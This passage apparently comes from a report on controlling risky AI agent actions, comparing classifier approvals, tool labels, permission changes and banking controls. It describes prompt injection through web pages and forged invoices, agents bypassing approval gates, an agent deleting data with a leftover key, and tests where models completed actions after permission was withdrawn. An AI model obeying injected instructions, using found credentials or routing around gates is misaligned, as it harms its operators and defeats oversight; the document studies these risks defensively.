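All but the last figure come from the companies that sell the classifiers. The 17% is probably the best guide to ordinary work because it is based on real actions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Requests that leave the scope open, like those Ji and colleagues wrote, make this mistake more likely.

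Anthropic could have missed fewer real cases by using only its fast first filter, which is instructed to block when in doubt. That filter missed 6.6% of them but also stopped 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter stops, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This is a reasonable trade for a product whose users dislike interruptions. A gate that asks for a proof when a call is flagged could keep the cautious filter, because the agent could usually prove a harmless call safe and carry on. This works only for tools that have a formal model.

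A classifier's misses also reduce the benefit of requiring proof. In the invoice example, the proof requirement stopped 60% of harmful payments. If a classifier with a 17% miss rate chose which payments needed a proof, that share would fall to about 50%, and the benefit would drop from 28.80 euros per payment to 23.90. A fixed rule that every payment needs a proof avoids this loss. So it makes sense to assign the top tier by fixed rule when a tool's consequences are obviously serious, and to use a classifier only to add other actions to that tier.

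Even a good classifier can't detect danger that isn't in the text it reads. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a routine command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes files that the next build will recreate, but in another the project's settings make the same command delete the source code. They ran six existing approval systems on 682 coding tasks, and between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode was among the six, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier.

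Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed container and records what it changed. A model then reads a summary of the changes and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 6.7% of tasks. On 102 other tasks, in which a harmless-looking tool hid the damage, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the six systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The water company could classify the deletion of its old database by first running it on a copy. It couldn't test the invoice payment this way, because the container has no network connection to reach a bank.

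*AgentTrust* shows another weakness. Its fixed rules chose the right response, such as allowing or blocking, in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, but the right risk level in only 73.7%. Wrong risk levels hardly matter in a system that only allows or blocks actions, but in the hybrid the level determines whether the agent needs a proof. If AgentTrust crashes or can't reach the model it consults, it sensibly sends the action to review, which is close to failing closed (refusing when the check can't finish).

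### The maker of the tool

The programmers who wrote a tool know best what its code does. They also have a reason to give it a milder Model Context Protocol label, because many agent programs will then run the tool without asking the user first.

The protocol treats all such labels as hints. A tool's maker can mark it read-only even if it deletes files, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) team explains on its blog. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use a flag it can't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted programs to ignore labels from untrusted sources. The designers compromised by keeping the labels and letting each program decide how much weight to give them. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires programs to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server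 (the software that offers the tools). The default for an unlabeled tool is to assume that it changes things, may destroy them and reaches the outside world. Many makers supply no labels, and agent programs differ in how strictly they apply that default.

An honest maker can also misclassify a tool, because the danger depends on what else the agent can do. A tool that searches the company's email is fairly safe alone. But if the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages, one of those pages can contain instructions to find private emails and forward them. The maker of the search tool can't know which other tools a customer has connected. The specification also lets a server's tools change over time, so a company that has checked the labels once needs to check them again.

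The company can still use an untrusted label, as long as the label can only raise an action's class. Wrongly trusting a "destructive" label on a stranger's tool leads at most to a needless check, whereas wrongly trusting a "read-only" label could lead to the loss of a database. Waghmare and Sufi compared makers' labels with their own classes for the same tools. Taking the stricter of the two would have raised the class of 85 tools.

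### The company and its users

The company that deploys the agent has information that no model or toolmaker has, such as whether its backups work and which pump serves the hospital. It also suffers much of the damage when an action goes wrong. But it pays the whole cost of the proofs, and it has less reason to give a high class to actions that mainly endanger other people. A bad chlorine dose, for example, harms its customers first and affects the company only through lawsuits and fines. Hsu and colleagues list among the limitations of their own scheme that both vendors and financial firms have an incentive to classify favourably. Companies also misclassify out of ignorance. A firm's policy may state that an agent can only read data while the agent's credential lets it write, and Hsu and colleagues want such conflicts recorded.

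Departments within a company may disagree about how to classify an action. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose two layers of policy to handle this. A root policy sets the basic requirements, and an operational policy can add to them but can't remove, weaken or reinterpret them. At the water company, the finance department could demand a second signature on payments but couldn't drop the requirement for proof. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence never satisfies a requirement.

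Users know what they want done, which classifiers tend to misread, but users are much worse at rating danger. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But by June 2026, almost half of the real users active on Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

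The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may often dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but they are evidently attentive. The water company should therefore ask the clerk which supplier to pay and for what, and let the company's rules determine the tier. Anthropic has already taken some of this authority away from users. Auto mode sets aside their broadest permission rules, and its classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. A user who insists has to switch modes or run the command personally.

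### Raising a class and lowering it

Action classifications have to change as tools do, and an attacker who can't get past the proof may try to get the action reclassified instead. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that restricts an agent's tool calls. An ordinary program checks every proposed change to the restrictions by comparing the old set of permitted calls with the new one. A change that permits new calls goes to an approver, and any other change needs no approval. The company can set the approver to refuse everything, ask a person or accept everything. Under either of the first two settings, the agent's rights can't expand unless somebody explicitly agrees. The paper proves this property, which it calls monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker has hijacked the language model, because the model doesn't make the comparison.

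A change to the tiers should be judged by whether it enlarges the set of calls that can run without a proof. Moving an action up into the proof tier shrinks that set, so any of the candidates could do it, including the agent. Moving an action down enlarges the set and needs approval. A swap that frees one action and restricts another also needs approval, since otherwise an agent could gain a new right by giving up one it never uses. Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to add its sender to a list of payees exempt from proof. The assistant might propose the change, but the finance manager would have to agree to it. She might approve it without reading it, as people do with routine requests, but requests to widen the agent's rights should be rare enough for her to read them.

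The rule for changing a classification only covers changes that somebody proposes. If Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, withdrew its 48-hour undo window, deleting a customer's storage would become much more dangerous without anyone changing how that action is classified. Classifications therefore also need expiry dates.

### Standards bodies, payment networks and assessors

Some outside bodies could set classes for many companies at once. The Model Context Protocol has an interest group on risk labels, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both agents and tools, so they know the practical problems, but they also benefit from rules that don't slow their products down. According to the group's charter, there are six separate proposals for changing the labels. The members could agree on what "destructive"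 means, but they can't tell the water company which of its databases matter.

A payment network has better information about payments because it can see how often similar transfers turn out to be fraudulent across many customers. It has a reason to demand strict checks where it bears the losses and to accept lenient ones where it earns a fee per transaction. It usually sees the amount and the payee without the purchase order, so it could require a proof for large payments to new accounts but couldn't identify a duplicate invoice. It also has no control over how actions other than payments, such as operating a pump, are classified.

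An outside assessor can check a company's classification without replacing it. Hsu and colleagues put an agent's lists of permitted and prohibited action classes into a document, the Agent Reliability Profile, along with how autonomous the agent is, where it works and what controls surround it. Each of these four parts has one of three levels of assurance:

- Asserted: the company compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent.
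- Validated: the company tests the agent in its own environment.
- Verified: a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests.

A profile takes the level of its weakest part. If an assessor has verified the company's controls but the company has only asserted its list of permitted actions, the profile counts as asserted. Observed behaviour can also override the paperwork. If a person is supposed to approve every material action but the logs show that they approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous.

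An assessment covers the agent only as it was when tested. In the worked examples, a profile expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially. A more serious problem is that an assessor who depends on the company for fees would have a reason to accept its classifications. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled the rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. They also list as an open question how consistently different reviewers would classify the same actions.

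### What the law settles

A law could correct the company's incentive to underrate harm to other people by requiring a check whatever the company thinks of the cost. Current rules mostly classify something broader than a single action. The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and imposes duties on the high-risk ones, including record-keeping and human oversight. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, so an agent that controls chlorine dosing would probably qualify, while one that only pays invoices probably wouldn't. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act requires human oversight without defining degrees of autonomy and leaves the reliability of deployed agents unmeasured. An agent that reads the chlorine sensor and one that sets the dose could therefore be in the same category. In some cases the Act also lets a provider decide that a system on the list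 isn't high-risk, provided it documents why.

American banking guidance leaves more open. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, their guidance on model risk management, which excludes generative and agentic AI. For those systems, the agencies tell banks to rely on their broader risk-management practices. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives banks flexibility but say it has left a gap in what supervisors expect. They offer their own profiles to fill that gap, so they have some interest in saying it exists.

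Singapore has come closer to regulating agents at the moment they act. In July 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with industry partners. In this reference model, software checks the agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, the institution's controls and the relevant risk thresholds before an action runs, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. The model is for finance, and none of its checks is a formal proof.

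The water company would thus be left to choose its own tiers. Drinking-water rules would still govern tap water quality and might supply some of the numbers for the safety specification. But the company would decide whether the assistant must provide a formal proof before changing the dose.

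## What banks and IT departments do with risky actions

Banks have sorted payments into tiers for years, and in the European Union a regulation sets many of the boundaries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) specifies when a bank or other payment provider must apply strong customer authentication, which requires customers to identify themselves with at least two of three types of evidence: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For an online payment, this produces a single-use code that works only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to, so the code fails if a criminal alters either one on the way to the bank.

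### Payments that skip the check

A provider may skip authentication for payments on a fixed list, provided that it monitors payments for fraud.

| Payment | Condition for skipping authentication |
|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | At most €50, and since the last authentication either at most €150 in total or at most five payments |
| Small online payment | At most €30, and since the last authentication either at most €100 in total or at most five payments |
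| Fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | No limit on the amount |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | Authentication whenever the customer creates or changes the list |
| Repeat of the same amount to the same payee | Authentication for the first payment |
| Transfer between a customer's own accounts at one provider | No limit on the amount |
| Company payment through a dedicated business system | The supervisor accepts the system as equally secure |
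| Online payment that the provider rates as low-risk | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

The water company's 4,800-euro invoice is above every amount in the table, but it could still skip the check if the supplier were on the company's trusted list. Adding a supplier to the list always requires authentication, so the regulation has stricter rules for widening an exemption than for using it. *Progent* takes the same approach to an agent's permissions. A duplicate invoice from a trusted supplier would skip the check, as it would with L3M's approved payees.

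The running totals stop somebody with a stolen card from making small payments all day. The totals for online payments count only previous payments, so read literally, they allow slightly more than they appear to. A thief who has spent exactly 100 euros may spend another 30, for a total of 130. If the provider counts payments instead, a sixth 30-euro payment can follow the first five, for a total of 180. A gate for agents should include the call it is checking in the total, as the proof about the water company's monthly cap did.

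### How a fraud rate sets the limit

The last row of the table is the most useful one for agents. A provider's fraud rate is the value of its fraudulent online payments of one type, divided by the value of all its online payments of that type, over 90 days. The lower the rate, the larger the payments it may exempt:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
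|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

A provider whose customers make a billion euros of online card payments in a quarter may exempt payments of up to 500 euros from customer authentication if fraud stays within 100,000 euros, and payments of up to 250 euros if fraud stays within 600,000 euros. If fraud exceeds 1.3 million euros, the provider may not use this exemption at all. It must also assess each payment as it happens and authenticate the customer if it finds, for example, unusual spending, malware or a strange location.

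The rate covers authenticated payments as well as exempt ones, so a provider can't lower it by leaving out fraud that got past its strict check. It also includes money that the provider later recovered. If the rate goes over the limit, the provider must tell its supervisor immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that range, and it may resume only after a quarter back within the limit. Auditors check the method and the figures every year, and an external auditor must do so at least every third year.

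This partly solves the problem of companies classifying their own actions too generously. The provider still judges each payment, but the regulator wrote the scale, and the provider's place on that scale depends on its own fraud losses. Providers have a reason to cut fraud, because doing so means fewer interruptions for their customers.

### What the fraud figures show

Fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) totalled 4.2 billion euros in 2024, up from 3.5 billion in 2023, according to the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, published in December 2025 by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

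Authentication seems to work well for cards. The EBA and ECB report that authenticated card payments had less fraud than others, and that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require authentication. Foreign sellers differ from domestic ones in other ways too, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

For credit transfers, which move money directly from one account to another, the benefit was less clear. The value of fraudulent transfers rose by 24% to 2.5 billion euros, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*. More than half of that value came from tricking the payer, a share that rose sharply in a year (Payment Expert, 2025). The criminal might pose as the customer's bank and persuade her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She then authenticates herself correctly,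 and the code matches the amount and payee on her screen. The check doesn't detect the fraud because it establishes only that she approved the payment, which she did. Users bore a substantial share of the losses.

The EBA and ECB also describe new fraud that targets exempt payments. Criminals appear to have moved towards whatever the check doesn't cover, although the totals can't show how much of the new fraud would have happened anyway. An agent that pays a forged invoice is like the customer on the phone, because it has real credentials and intends to pay.

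### The rules that will replace these

The EU has nearly finished a new Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on it in November 2025. The Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the amounts in the tables above will probably stand until about the end of 2028. They may change after that, because the regulation has the EBA draft new exemptions.

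When a customer is tricked into making a payment, the new rules respond mainly by shifting the loss to the bank. If a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, the bank must refund a consumer unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence on the consumer's part. That rule doesn't cover fraudsters who pose as a relative or a courier. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April also requires the payer's provider to screen every payment for fraud before carrying it out. A provider that can't show it screened a payment must refund it, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

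A smaller provision, the delay on raising spending limits, may be the easiest to copy. When customers raise their own limit by app or phone, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. Customers can shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change is delayed too. If a forged invoice led an agent to request a higher limit, the same delay would give the finance manager a chance to notice.

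### Dual control

For large transfers, many banks also use dual control, in which one employee enters a payment and another has to approve it, so one careless or dishonest person can't send the money alone. Dual control has failed in at least two different ways.

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. To get around a limitation in the bank's software, staff had entered the payment as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and they meant to divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required changing three settings, but the contractor who entered the payment changed only one. A second contractor checked the entry and a Citibank manager gave the final approval, both believing that the principal would stay inside the bank.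 The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

Some lenders kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in February 2021 that they were entitled to it, and Citibank did not win its appeal until September 2022.

Three people checked that payment, but they shared one wrong belief about what the settings did, so the second and third checks added almost nothing. A proof requirement could have caught the error by requiring a proof that the total leaving the bank was no more than the interest due. Only $7.8 million was due and nearly $900 million was leaving, so no such proof would have existed under an accurate model of the payment software. But if the engineer who wrote the model had shared the staff's belief about the settings, the gate would have accepted a valid proof and sent the money.

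The second failure was a theft in February 2016, when criminals broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out almost $1 billion from the bank's account there. They sent the orders through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions, using the credentials of authorized staff. SWIFT later warned its members that the attackers in such cases had obtained logins with the authority to create, approve and submit messages. Dual control works only if a different person uses each login, and here the thieves could carry out both steps.

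The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other thirty. A bank along the way queried a misspelt payee, which saved $20 million. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared into casinos. People at other institutions limited the loss because they saw the orders without relying on Bangladesh Bank's computers. Researchers at the security company BAE Systems found malware, apparently from the attack, that altered the SWIFT software so that a failed internal check counted as a success. It also tampered with the printed confirmations.

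The water company could repeat either failure. If the assistant drafts both the payment and the summary that the finance manager reads, she will approve what the summary describes. If the assistant runs on a computer where she is still logged in, it may be able to approve the payment itself.

### Changes to IT systems

IT departments face a similar choice when someone wants to change a live system. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, divides changes into standard, normal and emergency changes.

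A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as replacing a failed disk with an identical one. The department assesses the procedure once, writes it down and approves it in advance, so staff can repeat it without asking. A normal change, such as moving the billing system to a new database, needs its own assessment, approval and date. An emergency change, such as fixing a security hole that attackers are already using, can't wait for that. A smaller group approves it quickly, and the full paperwork and review often come afterwards.

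The emergency route is a loophole, because anyone tired of waiting can declare an emergency. Departments discourage this by reviewing emergency changes afterward and asking why a team needs so many. These reviews work on employees, who care about their reputation and have to explain themselves. An agent that can declare its own emergency has no such reason to hold back, and an attacker who controls the agent will declare one immediately.

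Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, works in a similar way. During an outage, an engineer who normally can't touch the live database gets access for a few hours, and every use sets off an alert. Microsoft advises customers of its cloud directory to keep at least two emergency accounts, set up an alert for every sign-in, and test the accounts at least every 90 days. The important feature is that the engineer's access expires, whereas the key the agent used to wipe PocketOS's data still worked when the agent found it.

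A company that requires proofs will also need an emergency route, because some day the proof checker will be down when the chlorine dose has to change. The safest route is for an operator to make the change by hand while the agent stays locked out until the checker is back.

DORA, a research group now at Google, surveyed about a thousand IT professionals for its 2019 report on software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose firms required a manager or committee outside the team to approve changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a category based on how quickly and reliably teams release software. DORA recommended review by colleagues while the work is under way, backed by automated tests.

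This is probably because a committee reads a description of the change and rarely the change itself. Waiting for approval also encourages teams to bundle many changes, and large bundles are harder to test and undo. But these are survey correlations. Firms whose changes often fail may have set up committees for that reason, and if the committees then helped, the two effects could cancel out. The finding doesn't show that outside approval is useless, but it does give reason to doubt that it works.

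DORA's later surveys support the same mechanism. In 2023, teams with faster code reviews had about 50% higher delivery performance. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in release stability, which the researchers suspected was due to larger bundles of changes. In 2025, AI use was associated with faster delivery, but the link with instability remained. A team whose agents write more code than anybody can review has the same problem as a team that waits for a committee to approve its changes.

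### Knight Capital's routine update

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it updated the software on eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what happened next.

A technician missed the eighth server, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never retested the old function. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders for them without registering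 that they were complete.

Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had set them up as alerts or acted on them. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

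Most classification schemes would have rated this update as low risk, because it was an ordinary installation on machines that Knight owned and engineers could reverse it in minutes. The danger came from what those machines were connected to and from forgotten code. Each order would also have looked minor on its own.

The SEC concluded that a double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. This is consistent with DORA, because a second technician would have compared the eight servers directly, while a committee would have read a form saying that the update covered all eight.

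A limit on the running total would have worked even if nobody had noticed the server. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its position grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode almost immediately.

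Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to quote live prices. It fixed that fault but did not ask which other systems could send wrong orders. The firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

### What carries over to agents

An agent's exemptions could depend on measured losses, as a payment provider's do. The water company might let its assistant make small payments without a proof as long as harmful ones stayed rare, and lower the limit if they became more common. But one company makes too few payments to measure such low rates quickly. On the card scale, a 100-euro exemption requires a rate below 0.13%. To be 95% confident of that, the company needs about 2,300 payments in a row without a harmful one, which would take over two years at 1,000 payments a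 year. The 500-euro exemption requires a rate below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 payments, or thirty years. The comparison is rough because the regulation measures fraud by value. A new model would also restart the count. A payment network or an agent's vendor could get an answer much sooner by pooling results from many customers.

Running totals work for AI agents almost unchanged, as long as they cover the whole company. Knight Capital had limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. Without a company-wide limit, ten agents that may each spend 100 euros without a proof can spend 1,000 euros in total.

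Exceptions also need a record that someone reviews. Knight's 97 emails did not prevent its trading loss because staff generally did not review them when they arrived. European payment providers must record the number and value of payments made under each exemption, and how much of that value was fraudulent, so a bad exemption shows up in the figures. A gate could keep similar records of every call that runs without a proof.

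The assumption that proper approval makes an action acceptable doesn't carry over to agents. In *The Blueprint Already Exists*, an essay that also pitches a business idea, ssavitt argues that financial record-keeping is an exact model for governing agents. The proposed gate would check that somebody has approved the action, that the approval is current and that nobody has used it before, but it would deliberately not judge whether the action is a good idea. It would have stopped an agent that nobody had authorised, but it would have passed the Revlon payment, which had all its approvals, and most of the transfers that tricked customers make. A theorem about the amount leaving the bank concerns the action's effect rather than its approval. Approval still matters, because a theorem that an invoice matches a purchase order is of little use unless a person really placed the order.

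The other difference is speed. Banking controls are designed for people who take hours to do damage and supervisors who take months to react. Citibank discovered its mistake the next day, and the New York Fed had time to hold thirty of the thirty-five fraudulent orders. A payment provider may exceed its fraud limit for two quarters before it loses an exemption. An agent can send thirty-five payments in seconds, and Knight's software, far simpler than any current agent, brought down a large firm in 45 minutes. An agent's exemption should therefore end automatically at the first breach of a limit, and a person should have to restore it.

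## Making sure no serious action avoids the check

Tiers and proofs can't stop a call that never reaches the gate, and neither can ending an agent's exemption at its first breach of a limit. The water company may classify every payment correctly and still lose money if the assistant can also pay by a route that nobody connected to the gate.

### One payment from request to record

Suppose the assistant asks to pay the 4,800-euro invoice. The request has to go to the gate instead of the bank. The gate rewrites it in a standard form with the paying account, the payee's account number, the amount, the currency and the highest possible fee, so that "4.800 EUR" and "4800.00 euros" are written the same way. It looks up the tier, writes down the proof obligation and passes the agent's proof to the checker. If the checker accepts the proof, the gate itself sends the payment to the bank. It then records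 the request, the tier, the proof and the bank's reply. It should record refusals too, since a run of refused payments may be the first sign that somebody has hijacked the agent.

The standard form must leave no detail of the action to be decided later. Wu and colleagues require this in EBL-Core, their specification for the last point at which a system can still refuse an action. In their example, somebody has authorised a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) to an approved recipient. The agent must submit one exact transfer, in this case 7,500 USDC with a fee of at most 25, and the system computes a digital fingerprint of it. Any permission covers only the transfer with that fingerprint, so a different recipient or amount needs a new decision. By the same rule, the water company's gate should reject a request to pay "the supplier's usual account", because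 whoever next edits the supplier register could change who gets paid.

### Every route to the effect

Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper applies the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also advises designers to refuse access by default, because an error in a rule that grants permission tends to block someone, who complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed.

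The hybrid requires proof for only some actions, but every call must still pass through the gate, because the gate can't look up the tier of a call that bypasses it. Reading the pump log, for example, needs no proof, but the request still has to go through the gate. Tiers therefore reduce the work of modelling and proving, but not the work of intercepting calls.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve, and claims to have achieved it can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway built into the core of an operating system for agents. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through a check, but withdrew the claim after a later test listed the paths one by one and found 59, of which 43 went through a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are popular software for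 building agents and connecting them to tools. By default, they leave the developer who installs them to decide whether to authorise each call.

A single missed path lets an action bypass the gate. The test code for *CONTINUITY* (2026), a system that issues signed permits for agents' actions, includes a direct path to the protected effect. With mediation switched off, the effect happened even though every permit and receipt on the normal path was correct. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires installers to list the kinds of effect to protect and to route every equivalent interface through the same control. For the water company, that means starting from "money leaves our account" and "the chlorine level changes", then finding every program that can cause either. Starting from a list of the assistant's tools would miss the pump maker's remote maintenance link.

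### Why the gate holds the credentials

If the assistant has the bank password, it can make payments without going through the gate. Giving the password only to the gate prevents this, because the bank rejects payment requests without the password. The company then has to protect one set of credentials, which is easier than anticipating every program an agent might use.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that lets the agent refer to each secret by a placeholder name and substitutes the real value only after it has authorised the call. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires the interfaces that change infrastructure to reject every credential except the broker's own. Without this requirement, an old key in a forgotten file would still work, like the one an agent used to wipe PocketOS's storage.

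Anthropic keeps access tokens out of the sandbox where Claude's generated code runs. It stores the tokens for custom tools in a vault, and a separate proxy makes the calls. Narrower tokens would also limit the damage, but Anthropic objects that they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. This is a good argument for moving the credentials out of the sandbox, but the gate's own credentials should still be narrow. A gate that holds every credential in the company is an attractive target, and the water company's gate doesn't need one that can close the bank account.

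Nobody can prove from a gate's design that the gate holds the only credentials. Wu and colleagues list exclusive credentials and complete mediation as assumptions about each installation, which EBL-Core can't establish. The company has to check that these assumptions hold, and check again whenever it adds software.

### One act in different systems

The same payment can look different depending on where the agent runs. A coding agent on an employee's computer might issue it as a shell command, a line of text that the operating system carries out. An agent built with a software kit would make a tool call. On another company's platform, the payment might be one step in a workflow, and the water company might see only a status change. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes putting all of these into one portable record, called an action certificate.

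The certificate goes through five checkpoints. Before the agent acts, the system decides whether to allow the action, warn about it, simulate it first, hold it for approval or block it. It then opens the record and notes the agent's assumptions, for example that the invoice matches a purchase order. If the policy requires human approval, the action waits for it. Finally, the system writes down the outcome and the evidence. The record also describes the boundary that the action crosses, such as whether the destination is public and whether the agent is using a company or personal account.

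How much the system can do at these checkpoints depends on how it connects to the agent's software. Wang grades the connections:

| Connection | Grade | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent's software | Strong | Takes part in every checkpoint |
| Hooks that run before and after each tool | Strong | Steps in close to the tool's use |
| Adapter that forwards session events | Moderate | Partial control |
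| Gateway at an interface | Moderate | Acts before the agent's software proceeds |
| Bridge to a hosted platform | Selective | Depends on what the platform forwards |
| Observer | Weak | Learns of the action afterwards |

These grades reflect how closely a control is tied to the agent's software, not how hard the control is to avoid. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor of tool calls detects only the actions that an agent declares. Wang rates a gateway with the only bank credentials "moderate", but for payments it is a better place for a proof requirement than code inside the agent's software.

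Wang's records also show whether an approval could have stopped the action, and this distinction matters more to the hybrid. In the "pre-execution gate" class, the system can pause the action before it has any effect. In the "observe only" class, it receives evidence only afterwards. The remaining classes cover actions that another program controlled and actions that ran with no firm check beforehand. Two payments can therefore both have approvals even though the system could have stopped only one of them. A proof requirement is effective only where a gate can stop the action, so the water company should keep top-tier actions off any platform that it can only observe.

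The "proof" in Wang's title is a record that software can replay. The software recomputes the decision from the stored inputs and reports missing evidence, an altered record, or a change in the policy or the risk rating. This is a good version of the signed record, but it doesn't include a theorem about the payment.

Wang tested the system on 96 traces, made by replaying 24 scenarios in four families of agent software: software kits, gateways, managed platforms and observers. The system chose the expected response (allow, simulate, ask for approval or block) every time, while fixed rules did so 58.3% of the time. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40% of the actions they blocked should have been blocked. Without the information about boundaries, the system's accuracy fell to 87.5%.

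The perfect score is weak evidence because Wang wrote the tests for his own company's system and has not published the scenarios, thresholds or detailed rules, and the 96 traces contain only 24 distinct situations. It shows that the rules produce the answers Wang considers right. The figure for receipts is more informative. On average, the system had only 51.6% of the expected records from the agent's software, because some of the software reports little or nothing before it acts.

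### Between the check and the effect

Even after a call passes the gate, the call or the facts behind its approval can change before it takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for instance when somebody rewrote an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is.

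Agents often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the owner withdrew permission, or changed a fact that it depended on, while the agent was working. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. Two smaller models improved less, with unauthorised completions falling from 34 to 10 and from 26 to 15. Notifying the agent therefore helps, but permission can lapse after the agent last looks, so the final check has to happen at the point where the action takes effect.

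An agent can also invalidate its own approvals. In another test, a person approved two changes for version 7 of a record, and all five models sent them together. The first change created version 8, which the second approval didn't cover, but the standard software applied both.

Proofs can also miss a violation when each payment is checked separately. The water company has spent 15,000 euros of its 20,000-euro monthly cap, and the assistant proposes paying the 4,800-euro invoice and a 300-euro one at the same moment. Each payment has a valid proof because it fits under the cap on its own, even with a 20-euro fee. Together they would bring the total to 20,100 euros before fees, which is over the cap.

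The gate can prevent this by reserving the money before it sends the payment. In a single step that nothing can interrupt, it confirms that the total used in the proof is still current and sets aside 4,820 euros. That leaves 180 euros, so the 300-euro invoice can't be proved to fit. When the bank reports a fee of 5 euros, the gate releases the other 15 euros it reserved for fees. *Agenra* (2026) follows this order. Its core, written and verified in Lean, deducts from the agent's quota and uses up the approval before the tool runs.

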